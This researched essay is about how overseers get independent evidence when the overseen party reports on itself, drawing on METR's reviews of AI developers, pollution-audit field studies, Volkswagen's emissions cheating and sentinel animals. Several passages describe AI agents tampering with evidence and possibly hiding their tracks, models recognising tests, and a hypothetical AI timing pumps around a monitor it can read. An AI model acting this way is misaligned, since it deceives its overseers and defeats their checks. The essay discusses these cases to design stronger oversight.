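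In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models the company had in mid-July were low. It disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold, which it thought those models might already have crossed.

The review was part of a larger investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

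The main published measurement was an index of benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in pace. Scores from unreleased models rule out that reading, but only Anthropic could supply them.

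In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR had kept the right to reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

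Like the laboratory's list of certificates, the table at least lets readers know that evidence exists and what kind is missing. But METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

### Embedded evaluators and limits on their access

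An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside a developer's organisation with its internal data. Not all of METR's 2026 reviews worked this way. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic and ran a few tests of its own. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the report's internal version. They expected later reviews to be on different terms, following a new Anthropic policy on independent evaluators.

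| Subject of METR's review | Evidence | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests | Could review and edit the text, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment section of Anthropic's report | Internal version of the report | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| Attack on Hugging Face | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and talks with nine researchers | Could redact non-public information |
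| Acceleration at Anthropic | Internal data and about 15 interviews over eleven weeks | Redacted most of the key evidence |

An evaluator embedded at a developer can notice that something is missing and ask for it, as METR did at OpenAI, and can also compare the developer's private and public statements. Someone reading only a finished report can judge whether its evidence supports its conclusions, which is useful but more limited. For example, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

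Developers have reasons to limit access. If rapid progress is a danger, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. Opening old records takes time that engineers may need to contain an incident, and access can also create a security risk. According to The Decoder, METR wants incident investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. At OpenAI, METR could not run the main model from the attack because the company had deactivated and encrypted it and restricted access.

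These reasons are stronger against publication than against confidential inspection, because a developer can show an evaluator information that it would not want a competitor to read. But readers cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or spares the company embarrassment, and so far they have depended on the evaluator to object. METR, however, acknowledged that while drafting the report on Hugging Face, it knew harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its editorial decisions. It stands by its substantive conclusions.

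METR took no payment for either investigation, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs developers to grant it access in the future. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. Legal powers would make overseers less dependent on developers' goodwill and could keep trade secrets from competitors. But they would not recover events that the developer never logged or records that an AI had already altered.

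### Incidents that left no record

The known incidents are those that left evidence someone found and made public, so they may not be representative of AI incidents in general. Suppose an agent acts carelessly in 80 of 100 incidents and hides its tracks in the other 20. If overseers discover half of the careless cases and one in twenty of the hidden ones, they will know of 40 careless cases and one hidden case. Concealment will appear in about 2% of known incidents, although it occurred in 20% of all incidents.

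The real proportions are unknown. More incident reports could mean that AI systems are behaving worse, that people are looking harder, or that developers are publishing more. A developer that investigates thoroughly and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that keeps few records.

The evidence investigators find can help them judge how much they have probably missed. METR considered whether some agents in the Hugging Face attack might have erased all trace of their tampering. It thought this unlikely because the simple tests it found were far from complete erasure, and it would have expected more ambitious tampering to include some partly successful attempts that it could find. This argument is reasonable for agents that were still learning by trial and error and sharing their results on a board that investigators could read. It would be much weaker for an agent that already knew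 how to hide its tracks and didn't need to practise.

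## Field studies of firms and governments that report on themselves

Nobody knows what share of AI incidents go unrecorded, because no second record covers them all. Researchers have found or created a second record for some firms and governments that report on their own conduct. They have compared factories' audit reports with surprise measurements, cities' air readings with satellite data, cars' laboratory results with road tests, and national growth figures with night-time light. These comparisons show how inaccurate the self-reports were, and sometimes how conduct changed once overseers had another source.

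### Auditors chosen and paid by the plant

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. The safeguards are strict on paper, since the regulator can disqualify an auditor who files false reports and no plant may keep the same audit firm for more than three years in a row.

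Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. Before they began, regulators, auditors and plants all told them the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the visits and laboratory work for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

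The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two years from 2009. A random half of them received a package of four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, repeated a random 20% of the readings. These back-checks were unannounced and typically took place ten days after the auditor's visit.
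- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept the ordinary system. Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at a sample of these plants, whose auditors did not know this could happen.

The limit for particles in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, and that 7% were over. The colleges found 19% of plants just under the limit and 59% over.

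The colleges' readings did not bunch under the limit as the auditors' did. This counts against two innocent explanations: that plants spent only as much on cleaning as they needed to comply, and that the regulator set the limit at a level most plants already met. Either would have made the colleges' readings bunch too. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the colleges found. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit cost less than measuring, even when the plant was clean.

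| Measure | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, although some bunching remained. This made a report of compliance stronger evidence for the regulator. If auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation, a report of compliance from an ordinary auditor was only about 1.5 times as likely when the plant complied as when it did not, compared with about 7 times as likely under the reform.

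Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at a plant in the reformed group, so better auditors do not explain the difference.

### Cleaner plants, and a package that cannot be taken apart

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Nearly all the fall was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For a common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

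The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, also not a statistically significant change. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but not necessarily to within the limit. Accurate reports changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. In the past, it threatened closure or had utilities cut off in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over the limit, but in more than 70% where a reading was over ten times the limit.

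A few very dirty plants in the ordinary group also influence the average. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against capping because those plants had histories of violations and their other readings were also high.

The trial cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every plant in the reformed group received all of them. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. If nobody checked the readings, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or pass it back to the plant. Back-checks would do less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. If auditors were randomly assigned but still paid the old price, they could not afford to take the measurements.

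Reported pollution in the reformed group's audits rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, while it barely changed in the ordinary group. This hints that the pay had an effect. But everyone in the reformed group started accuracy pay at the same time, so something else that happened then could have caused the rise.

Some of the gap between audits and back-checks might also reflect a real but temporary clean-up, because auditors made appointments under both systems and a plant could run its filters properly for the day. Such a clean-up would not easily explain fees too low to pay for the readings. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the colleges might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

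METR's two investigations of AI developers were unpaid, but they match only part of this package because the developers can still decide whether to invite METR back, much as a Gujarat plant could decide whether to rehire its auditor. Auditors can also be influenced without money. An AI auditor with no fee at stake sometimes dropped a correct objection after the audited AI replied.

### Automated air monitors in Chinese cities

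An overseer can also remove the reporter from the path of the data. China did this when it automated its air monitoring as part of a campaign against pollution. Local officials had previously handled the readings, even though the central government judged those officials partly on the results. The new stations sent their data directly to the central government.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of pollution readings just before and just after cities automated their monitoring, which happened on different dates. Ordinary trends in pollution should be nearly the same on both sides of the date, so a sudden jump in the readings points to the new system. Reported concentrations of PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the air itself had not changed, the old figures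 were about 26% too low.

Satellite estimates of particles in the air showed no matching jump on those dates, which indicates that the air had not become dirtier. They cannot fully rule out a difference between the old and new instruments, because a more sensitive instrument would also give higher readings of the same air. However, officials had a clear motive to report low figures, and a purely technical difference between instruments would not have depended on that motive.

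The false readings also affected residents. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that people had been protecting themselves too little.

Later data from the automated network showed that national levels of PM2.5 (particles up to 2.5 micrometres across) fell by about 40% in the five years after their 2013 peak, according to *China's War on Pollution* by Greenstone, He and colleagues. Satellite data showed similar declines. Before automation, the central government would have had little reason to believe a city that reported such a fall.

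Cities could still influence what the monitors measured after monitoring was automated. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* used satellite data to compare areas close to automated monitors with areas farther away. Local governments concentrated their efforts near the monitors, and pollution there fell by 3.2% relative to the areas farther away. Nearby residents did breathe cleaner air, but the readings overstated the improvement for the city as a whole. An AI at the utility could do something similar by cleaning only the pipe behind the sampling tap. The effect is small compared with the 40% national decline, so it explains little of that decline.

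Officials can also exert influence through the firms that run the stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* examined a reform that assigned these firms to cities. The assignment was unrelated to a city's economy or environment, and no firm served its home city, so it resembled the random assignment in Gujarat. But a city could still award its assigned firm other contracts. Officials young enough to be eligible for promotion responded to the reform by awarding such contracts, while the study found no effect for those aged 58 or older. Air pollution dropped noticeably around the time the contracts were signed.

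The title reflects the suspicion that cities were buying influence over the monitors. A drop after a contract could also mean that the firm had helped to clean the air, and only a measurement the firm does not handle can distinguish the two explanations. For the utility's board, paying the county laboratory from a separate budget would not be enough if the AI could also send the laboratory other business.

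### Pollution on days without monitoring

In the United States, many air monitors have run only one day in six, because a technician has to visit and collect a filter. The Environmental Protection Agency used to publish the schedule a year ahead. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around 1,193 of these monitoring sites on days when the monitors were on and days when they were off.

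A six-day monitoring cycle suits a comparison of monitored and unmonitored days because weather, traffic and the working week do not follow it. The satellite data showed 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was roughly level across the five unmonitored days.

The gap was much larger than average when a county was at risk of breaking the limit. It was more than 7% if the county's PM2.5 reading in the previous month had exceeded 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the annual standard at the time, and almost zero when recent readings were low. For example, if a county's monitored days averaged 14.5 micrograms and its other days were 7% worse, the county would appear to be within the limit even though its true average was about 15.3.

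Satellite readings are a rough substitute for monitor readings, because a satellite measures particles in the whole column of air above a place at about 10:30 a.m., while a monitor samples air near the ground for 24 hours. Zou addresses this mainly with comparisons where nobody had a reason to time pollution. He found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was about 2.1% before the closure and disappeared afterwards, whereas an error in the satellite data would have remained.

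After the closures, pollution rose on days that used to be monitored and changed little on the rest. This suggests that polluters had been cutting back on monitored days without shifting the pollution to other days. Accurate readings from monitored days could therefore still understate pollution over the year.

Zou could not identify who was responsible. Factories would have had trouble coordinating on their own, but local governments had the air forecasts and a reason to avoid penalties. They were about 10% more likely on monitored days to issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. That increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in his data. The pollution gap was more common in counties with many makers of wood products, whose plants often have spare capacity and can shift production more easily than power stations can.

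The EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, repeated the test with data from 2014 to 2020 in its *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025). The results support the general concern but do not reproduce Zou's pattern. The evaluation found about 9% more pollution on off-days at monitors that ran every third day, where Zou had found no clear gap. Its result for monitors on the six-day schedule was inconclusive.

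A site-by-site analysis gives stronger support. Of 423 sites that did not run daily, 151 had significantly worse air when they were off and only 17 when they were on. Among 609 daily sites, the numbers were 22 and 24, so there was no clear direction. If the off-day gaps are real, 31 sites that appeared to meet the current PM2.5 standard would fail it.

The EPA objected that its own analyses did not support these findings, but did not share those analyses with the inspector general. The inspector general acknowledged that its national estimates did not exclude wildfires or account for other causes of pollution, and that it found no evidence of malicious behaviour at any particular site. Its outside measure combined satellite data with readings from ground monitors, so it was less independent of those monitors than the measure Zou used.

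Even so, the EPA stopped publishing the schedule in December 2024 and agreed to build a tool that screens for suspicious sites. State and local agencies still receive the schedule, which limits the benefit if local governments are the ones timing their efforts around it. Zou considers a random schedule but notes that it would be hard to staff at short notice and hard to keep secret if set in advance. Another option is to monitor more often. The EPA estimated in 1993 that daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for monitoring every sixth day.

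### Live readings and missing readings

A polluter with access to live readings could time its emissions without knowing the monitoring schedule. The inspector general describes a company in Texas that received data from the state's monitors every five minutes. A national news organisation alleged that the company used the data to adjust its emissions and lower the readings at a nearby monitor. Oklahoma gave the same company similar access, then withdrew it after receiving an allegation of such behaviour.

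This exposes a gap in the definition of an independent channel. Under the definition used so far, the AI has not compromised the county's solvent probe if it can read the probe but cannot write to it or filter it. But an AI with live readings could learn how much solvent the probe detects, at which hours and in which pipe, and run the pumps to avoid detection. The board should therefore withhold the county's readings from the AI until it is too late for the AI to act on them, unless it needs them to protect the public.

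Agencies that operate their own monitors can also leave readings out. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou devised a way to detect this without measuring the missing pollution. Local governments issue air-quality alerts when they forecast bad air. If a monitor tends to shut down on alert days, someone may be choosing when it runs.

A preliminary EPA analysis from 2022, described by the inspector general, tested for the same pattern using other data. At 79 of 1,343 PM2.5 sites, readings were missing more often on high-pollution days than on other days, but the analysis found no such pattern across the network as a whole. Equipment may fail more often in smoke or heat, so an overseer can use a screen like this to choose which sites to investigate, but not to establish intent.

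Few people were checking the data. In one 2024 audit, the EPA examined about 20 data points from a San Francisco Bay Area agency that would submit an estimated 446,004 PM2.5 entries over the three years covered. If 1% of entries were false, even a random sample of 20 would have about an 82% chance of including none of them. About 3,000 of the entries were codes explaining why a reading was missing, and a random sample of those would be a better use of the auditors' time.

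### Volkswagen's test-detecting software

The American test for new cars, which Volkswagen's diesel cars passed, was even more predictable than the air-monitoring schedule. The manufacturer usually performed the test itself, running the car on rollers in a laboratory through a published sequence of speeds.

In 2013 a nonprofit research group, the International Council on Clean Transportation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads in California, using portable instruments that sampled the exhaust as the cars moved. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit on rollers in a California state laboratory.

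Three cars are a very small sample, and real roads have hills, traffic and cold mornings that a laboratory does not. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit on the same kinds of roads, apart from some hilly driving. This showed that a diesel could comply outside the laboratory, but not why the Volkswagens had failed.

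Regulators waited more than another year for an explanation. Volkswagen recalled cars for a software update in December 2014, but California's regulator retested them and found that emissions were still too high. After regulators refused to approve the next year's models, Volkswagen admitted in September 2015 that its software detected tests and ran the full emission controls only during them. The software recognised a test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on test rollers.

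The road test was cheap and independent, and it showed that the official results were unrepresentative, but it took regulators with the power to withhold approval to establish deliberate deception. The distinction matters because government tests in Germany and Britain in 2016 found that many other manufacturers' diesels also emitted far more on the road than in the laboratory, yet the British tests found no other maker using software like Volkswagen's. Some manufacturers, for example, had set their emission controls to cut back in cool weather, which they said protected the engine.

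Zou compares the air-monitoring gap with the Volkswagen case, since emissions in both were lower than normal only while someone was measuring. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a model recognises a test, as AISI reported of newer Claude models. A surprise test helps only if it also looks like ordinary use. Changing the date of Volkswagen's laboratory test would have made no difference, because the software responded to the test rollers.

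### Night lights and reported growth

National governments have no outside auditor for most of their economic statistics. A government that wants to look successful can exaggerate its gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything its economy produces. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Luis Martínez, 2022) compares the reported GDP of 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with their brightness at night, recorded by American military weather satellites.

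Growing economies tend to give off more light. Using ratings of political freedom from Freedom House, Martínez found that the same increase in light accompanied more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies. He estimates that the most authoritarian governments overstated yearly growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 3% might be reported as about 4%.

This compares groups of countries, so it cannot show that a particular government lied in a particular year. It also uses the freest countries as the standard, so if they exaggerate too, the true overstatement in autocracies is larger than estimated.

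A more serious objection is that growth may produce light differently in autocracies. An economy that expands through oil exports or heavy industry might not brighten as much as one where households buy more lamps and shops stay open later. The older satellites also reached their maximum reading over the brightest city centres, so they could not record further growth there. Martínez found that the pattern persisted when he allowed for a wide range of differences between countries, including economic structure, but no study can account for every such difference.

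His better evidence is that the gap was larger when governments had more reason to exaggerate. It was larger when growth was low, before elections, and after a country became too rich for certain World Bank aid. Before that point, a country could lose the aid by overstating its income. A difference in how economies produce light could explain this pattern only if it changed at the same times.

The governments being checked also did not pay for the satellite data or choose which places the satellites covered. The United States built the satellites to observe clouds, and for most of the period few governments could have expected anyone to check their growth figures against the pictures. This lack of warning protects the data less once the method is public, although lighting up a whole country to match an invented growth rate would be expensive and easy to notice.

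## Laboratory tests of sentinel organisms

Like satellites and road tests, fish in a tank at the utility's intake could give overseers evidence that the party under scrutiny did not produce. But the board needs to know how fish respond to contamination to interpret what happens to them, and laboratory tests are the main way to find out.

### What makes a good sentinel

*Daphnia as a Sentinel Species for Environmental Health Protection* (Abdullahi, Li and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of a sentinel species to the miner's canary and draws three principles from it: a sentinel is more sensitive to the poison than people are, shares their environment, and shows an effect that is easy to detect.

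To learn anything from a healthy animal, an overseer also needs a dose-response curve, which relates the amount of poison to the size of the effect. Without one, a dead fish shows that something is wrong, but a live fish could mean that the water is clean or that the dose was too small to kill it. In the standard test for *Daphnia*, which are small freshwater crustaceans, toxicologists expose groups of them to a range of concentrations of a poison. They count how many can no longer swim after 24 and 48 hours, then calculate the concentration that immobilises half of them.

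Some responses do not rise steadily with the dose. *Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) Neurotoxicity in Sentinel and Non-Traditional Laboratory Model Systems* (Foguth, Sepúlveda and Cannon, 2020) reviews tests of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. After freshwater flatworms spent one day in PFOS, one of these chemicals, the activity of a nerve enzyme fell at the two lower doses and rose at the two higher ones. After five days it had risen at every dose. Someone who measured the enzyme in a wild flatworm could not infer the dose without knowing how long the exposure had lasted.

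The right species also depends on the hazard. Foguth and colleagues point out that whales are good sentinels for chemicals that dissolve in fat, because they have so much blubber, and that a migratory bird may spend half the year away from the pollution. Long-lived animals are better for studying cancer, and short-lived ones show the effects of ageing sooner.

### Why a small animal collapses first

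Before they had canaries, miners judged the air by a flame. An ordinary lamp gives good warning of low oxygen because it goes out when oxygen falls to about 17%, while a person at rest usually notices nothing until it reaches about 10%. Acetylene lamps burn until oxygen falls to 12 or 13%, according to the US Bureau of Mines' *Gases found in coal mines*, and some critics objected that this left miners less time to escape.

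Neither lamp warns of carbon monoxide, the colourless, odourless gas that fires and explosions leave behind. A miner would struggle to detect 1.5% of it with a safety lamp, although that much would overpower him almost at once. The Bureau of Mines' *Relative Effects of Carbon Monoxide on Small Animals* describes a party that tested the air only with safety lamps. The gas made 11 men collapse, and most of them lost consciousness.

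The physiologist John Scott Haldane investigated deaths in British colliery explosions in the 1890s and worked out how quickly the gas acts. Carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin, the substance that carries oxygen in the blood, about 250 times as strongly as oxygen does. A person becomes powerless when it has taken over about half the haemoglobin. Haldane, in *Causes de mort dans les explosions de mines et les incendies souterrains*, the French translation of his report, estimated the time this takes:

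- An adult's blood can hold about 2 pints of carbon monoxide, so half saturation takes 1 pint.
- A man at rest breathes 10 to 12 pints of air a minute and absorbs about 60% of the carbon monoxide in it.
- If the air contains 0.1% carbon monoxide, he absorbs about 0.007 pints a minute and reaches half saturation in a little over two hours.
- A man who is moving about breathes roughly three times as much air, and Haldane allowed him about an hour.
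- Doubling the concentration halves these times.

The victim can walk some way into the gas before he feels any symptoms, and by then his legs may be too weak for him to walk back.

The same process runs faster in a small animal. Yant, Patty and colleagues (1930) explain in *The Response of Japanese Waltzing Mice and Canaries to Carbon Monoxide* that canaries and mice breathe much more air relative to their blood volume than people do. Haldane had seen a similar difference when he breathed air with almost no oxygen. He stayed conscious for half a minute, while a mouse in the same air collapsed in convulsions within seconds.

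Rescuers used his mouse test after the 1897 Snaefell mine disaster on the Isle of Man, in which carbon monoxide killed 19 of a party of 30 men. *Progress in State Medicine*, a medical review of the time, reports that the test was very useful and that rats took twice as long to react as mice.

### How much warning the canary gave

The US Bureau of Mines tested several species in the early 1910s. The animal times in the table come from The Colliery Guardian (1913), a mining newspaper. The last column applies Haldane's estimate to a man who is moving about.

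| Carbon monoxide in the air | Canary | Mouse | Man powerless (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | Distress at 3 minutes, falls from perch at 18 | Slight weakness after 60 minutes | 38 minutes |
| 0.25% | Distress at 2 minutes, collapse at 3 | Distress at 6 minutes, collapse at 12 | 24 minutes |

At both concentrations, the canary collapsed about 20 minutes before the man would have become powerless. *Canaries, germs, and poison gas*, a history of Haldane's work, gives the same margin. The mouse would have given a useful warning at 0.25% but not at 0.16%, where it would still have looked almost healthy 20 minutes after the man could no longer walk.

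A researcher at the Bureau showed why people needed the warning. He spent 20 minutes in air with 0.25% carbon monoxide and left feeling little discomfort. An hour later he became very sick, and he took eight hours to recover. Pigeons would not have given him much warning. The Colliery Guardian reports that they showed only slight distress after 11 minutes in the same concentration. The Bureau also tried English sparrows, but they died in captivity.

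Canaries were least useful at low concentrations of carbon monoxide. *Tests of Carbon Monoxide Detector In Mines* (Harrington and Dyer, 1921) reports that canaries quickly showed distress at 0.15%, but that men doing hard work were quickly and seriously affected by anything above 0.1%. *Carbon-Monoxide Poisoning* (Hamilton, 1921) cites Haldane's finding that a man at active work in 0.1% walks unsteadily within an hour. Haldane spent a few hours in 0.07%, which made him dizzy at the slightest effort and left him with a headache for twelve hours. A crew that took a lively canary as proof that the air was safe could therefore have worked a whole shift in gas that was making them ill.

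High concentrations of carbon monoxide left too little time to act on a canary's warning. After a test explosion in the Bureau's experimental mine, the air in the main passage contained 0.16% carbon monoxide, while the air in a side passage 100 feet away, which had not yet been ventilated, contained 1.89%. By Haldane's arithmetic, a moving man would have only about three minutes at that level to get out or put on breathing apparatus, even if the canary collapsed at once.

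Yant and colleagues also report that an occasional canary tolerated the gas so well that it showed no symptoms until the men were already suffering. Cold air could make birds sit still, which slowed their breathing and their response. Mice tended to huddle in a corner, which reduced their sensitivity and made symptoms hard to see. Waltzing mice, a strain that runs in circles, might have avoided that problem.

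The Bureau also found that canaries that had collapsed and revived in fresh air responded to later exposures in about the same time as before. A rescue team could therefore guard against tolerant birds by testing each one in a known concentration, rejecting the slow ones and still using the rest, although this is an inference and not a practice the Bureau describes. Carrying two birds would also help, though cold air could still slow both at once.

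A bird also has to breathe the same air as the people it protects. In Toronto in June 1960, carbon monoxide from a faulty furnace killed a man, and a canary was singing in the room where his body was found. Lucas tells this story in *Carbon monoxide* to illustrate how draughts and air currents move the gas. The bird's survival was evidence about the air at its cage, which may have differed from the air the man breathed.

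By 1921 mines could also use a chemical detector. The user squeezed a rubber bulb to push air through a glass tube, then compared the resulting shade of green with a colour scale. This gave the gas concentration within a few minutes, which a canary could not do. But the tube tested the air only when someone squeezed the bulb, so it did not monitor continuously as a canary did.

### Water fleas on camera and mussels with sensors

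Water utilities have automated the same idea with *Daphnia* monitors, in which a camera films the animals as river water flows through a small chamber. Software measures features such as swimming speed, depth and spacing, and compares them with the animals' recent behaviour. It raises an alarm if several measurements change sharply together.

*Daphnia* suit this work partly because they can reproduce without mating. Abdullahi and colleagues note that a laboratory can breed genetically identical animals, which makes abnormal behaviour easier to recognise. But if one of these animals is insensitive to a pollutant, the others probably are too.

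Mussels normally keep their shells slightly open to feed and breathe, and close them when something irritates them. Technicians can monitor this without a camera by fixing a sensor to the shell that measures the gap. Warsaw's waterworks, for example, has used eight mussels this way. A closed mussel shuts out the water, so technicians cannot use it to tell whether the contamination has passed until it opens again.

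Mussels also close for reasons unrelated to pollution, so the operator has to decide how many must close before the alarm sounds. Suppose each of eight mussels is closed for its own reasons 10% of the time, a pollutant would close each with a probability of 0.8, and the system checks them every five minutes. If the mussels behave independently, the choice has these effects:

| Mussels that must be closed | Chance of detecting the pollutant at one check | False alarms |
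|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99.9% | About 1,150 a week |
| 3 | 99.9% | About 77 a week |
| 5 | 94% | About 1 a week |
| 7 | 50% | About 1 in 13 years |

These figures are invented, but they show why a detection threshold means little without its false-alarm rate. They also hold only if the mussels' false alarms are independent. A sudden temperature change or vibration from a nearby pump could close all eight mussels together, and no voting rule would filter that out. In *Daphnia* monitors, false alarms can come from air bubbles, cloudy water, ageing animals and newborn young that the camera counts as adults, among other things.

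The operator also needs to know how long a monitor takes to raise an alarm. *Live-Cell Systems in Real-Time Biomonitoring of Water Pollution* (Wlodkowic and Karpiński, 2021) compares commercial monitors that use single-celled organisms instead of animals. One takes a reading every ten seconds of the light from glowing bacteria, which dims when a poison disrupts their metabolism. Another takes about five minutes to measure how much oxygen a different kind of bacteria consumes. A third needs about 45 minutes to test whether algae are still photosynthesising normally. In a river flowing at half a metre per second, polluted water would travel 150 metres during the five-minute test and 1,350 metres during the 45-minute one. The algae monitor would have to be at least 1,350 metres upstream of the intake for the utility to close the intake in time.

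A monitor's machinery can fail before its organisms do. An early version of the glowing-bacteria monitor, introduced in 1990 with Yorkshire Water, was meant to run unattended for two weeks, but its automation proved unreliable and expensive, and the makers soon discontinued it. When German authorities evaluated the oxygen monitor on the Rhine and Main, river bacteria grew in its tubing and staff had to rinse and sterilise it every day, though later versions filter the water first.

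None of these systems can identify the pollutant. Wlodkowic and Karpiński see them as a supplement to chemical tests, which can identify a substance but may miss one that nobody thought to look for. An alarm is therefore a reason for the board to take a sample, as the chemist's call was.

Nobody can judge by eye whether water fleas are swimming 15% more slowly than yesterday, so the board would depend on software to measure their speed. As with the camera on the fish tank, the channel is independent only if the utility's AI does not control that software or its alarm settings.

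### Regulation, tolerance and insensitivity

An animal exposed to a pollutant can contain little of it. Mussels accumulate cadmium from the water, but they need only small amounts of zinc and excrete some of the excess. A large rise in the zinc around them may therefore produce only a small rise in their tissue. A laboratory could measure the mussels' zinc correctly and still underestimate the pollution.

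Foguth and colleagues review PFAS experiments that show two more versions of this problem. Roundworms accumulated PFOS but not a related chemical, PFBS, although PFBS also killed them at high enough doses. Zebrafish that spent 180 days in water containing a third compound had converted it into another. Their bodies contained no measurable amount of the original, so a test for that compound alone would have suggested that they had never been exposed to it.

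Pollution can also breed a population that no longer responds to it. Atlantic killifish, small estuary fish from the east coast of North America, survive in some harbours contaminated with industrial chemicals that kill the embryos of other killifish. In 2016 Noah Reid, Andrew Whitehead and colleagues compared the genomes of tolerant populations with those of neighbouring populations in cleaner water. The tolerant fish could withstand up to 8,000 times as much of the pollutants as their neighbours, and had repeatedly evolved changes in the same biochemical pathway. An observer who took thriving killifish as a sign of clean water would therefore misjudge the contaminated harbours, where a warning is most needed.

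The Bureau's tests of repeated exposure showed that a single canary did not become less sensitive, but they could not have revealed a change like the killifish's, which happened over generations as the sensitive fish died. Miners avoided this problem because they brought in birds bred above ground. Someone monitoring a river can avoid it too by restocking from a laboratory population that has never lived there. Some *Daphnia* have also adapted to pollution, and Abdullahi and colleagues propose using such strains to clean contaminated water, though their hardiness would make them poor candidates for an alarm.

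Amphibians may never have been as sensitive to contaminants as people assumed. Biologists have often called them canaries in the coal mine because they have permeable skin, live both in water and on land, and have declined around the world. *An examination of amphibian sensitivity to environmental contaminants: are amphibians poor canaries?* (Jacob Kerby and colleagues, 2010) used a database of thousands of standardised toxicity tests to compare how different groups of animals responded to the same chemicals in water. It found that amphibians were only moderately sensitive.

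That is good evidence against using frogs as general indicators of water pollution, but it does not cover every route of exposure. In 2013 Carsten Brühl and colleagues sprayed young common frogs with seven pesticide products, as a farmer might when treating a field with frogs in it. At the recommended rates, mortality ranged from 40% after seven days to 100% within an hour, depending on the product. Amphibian declines would also still be informative if amphibians were only moderately sensitive to chemicals, because disease and habitat loss harm them too. The declines are stronger evidence that something is wrong than that a chemical in the water is the cause.

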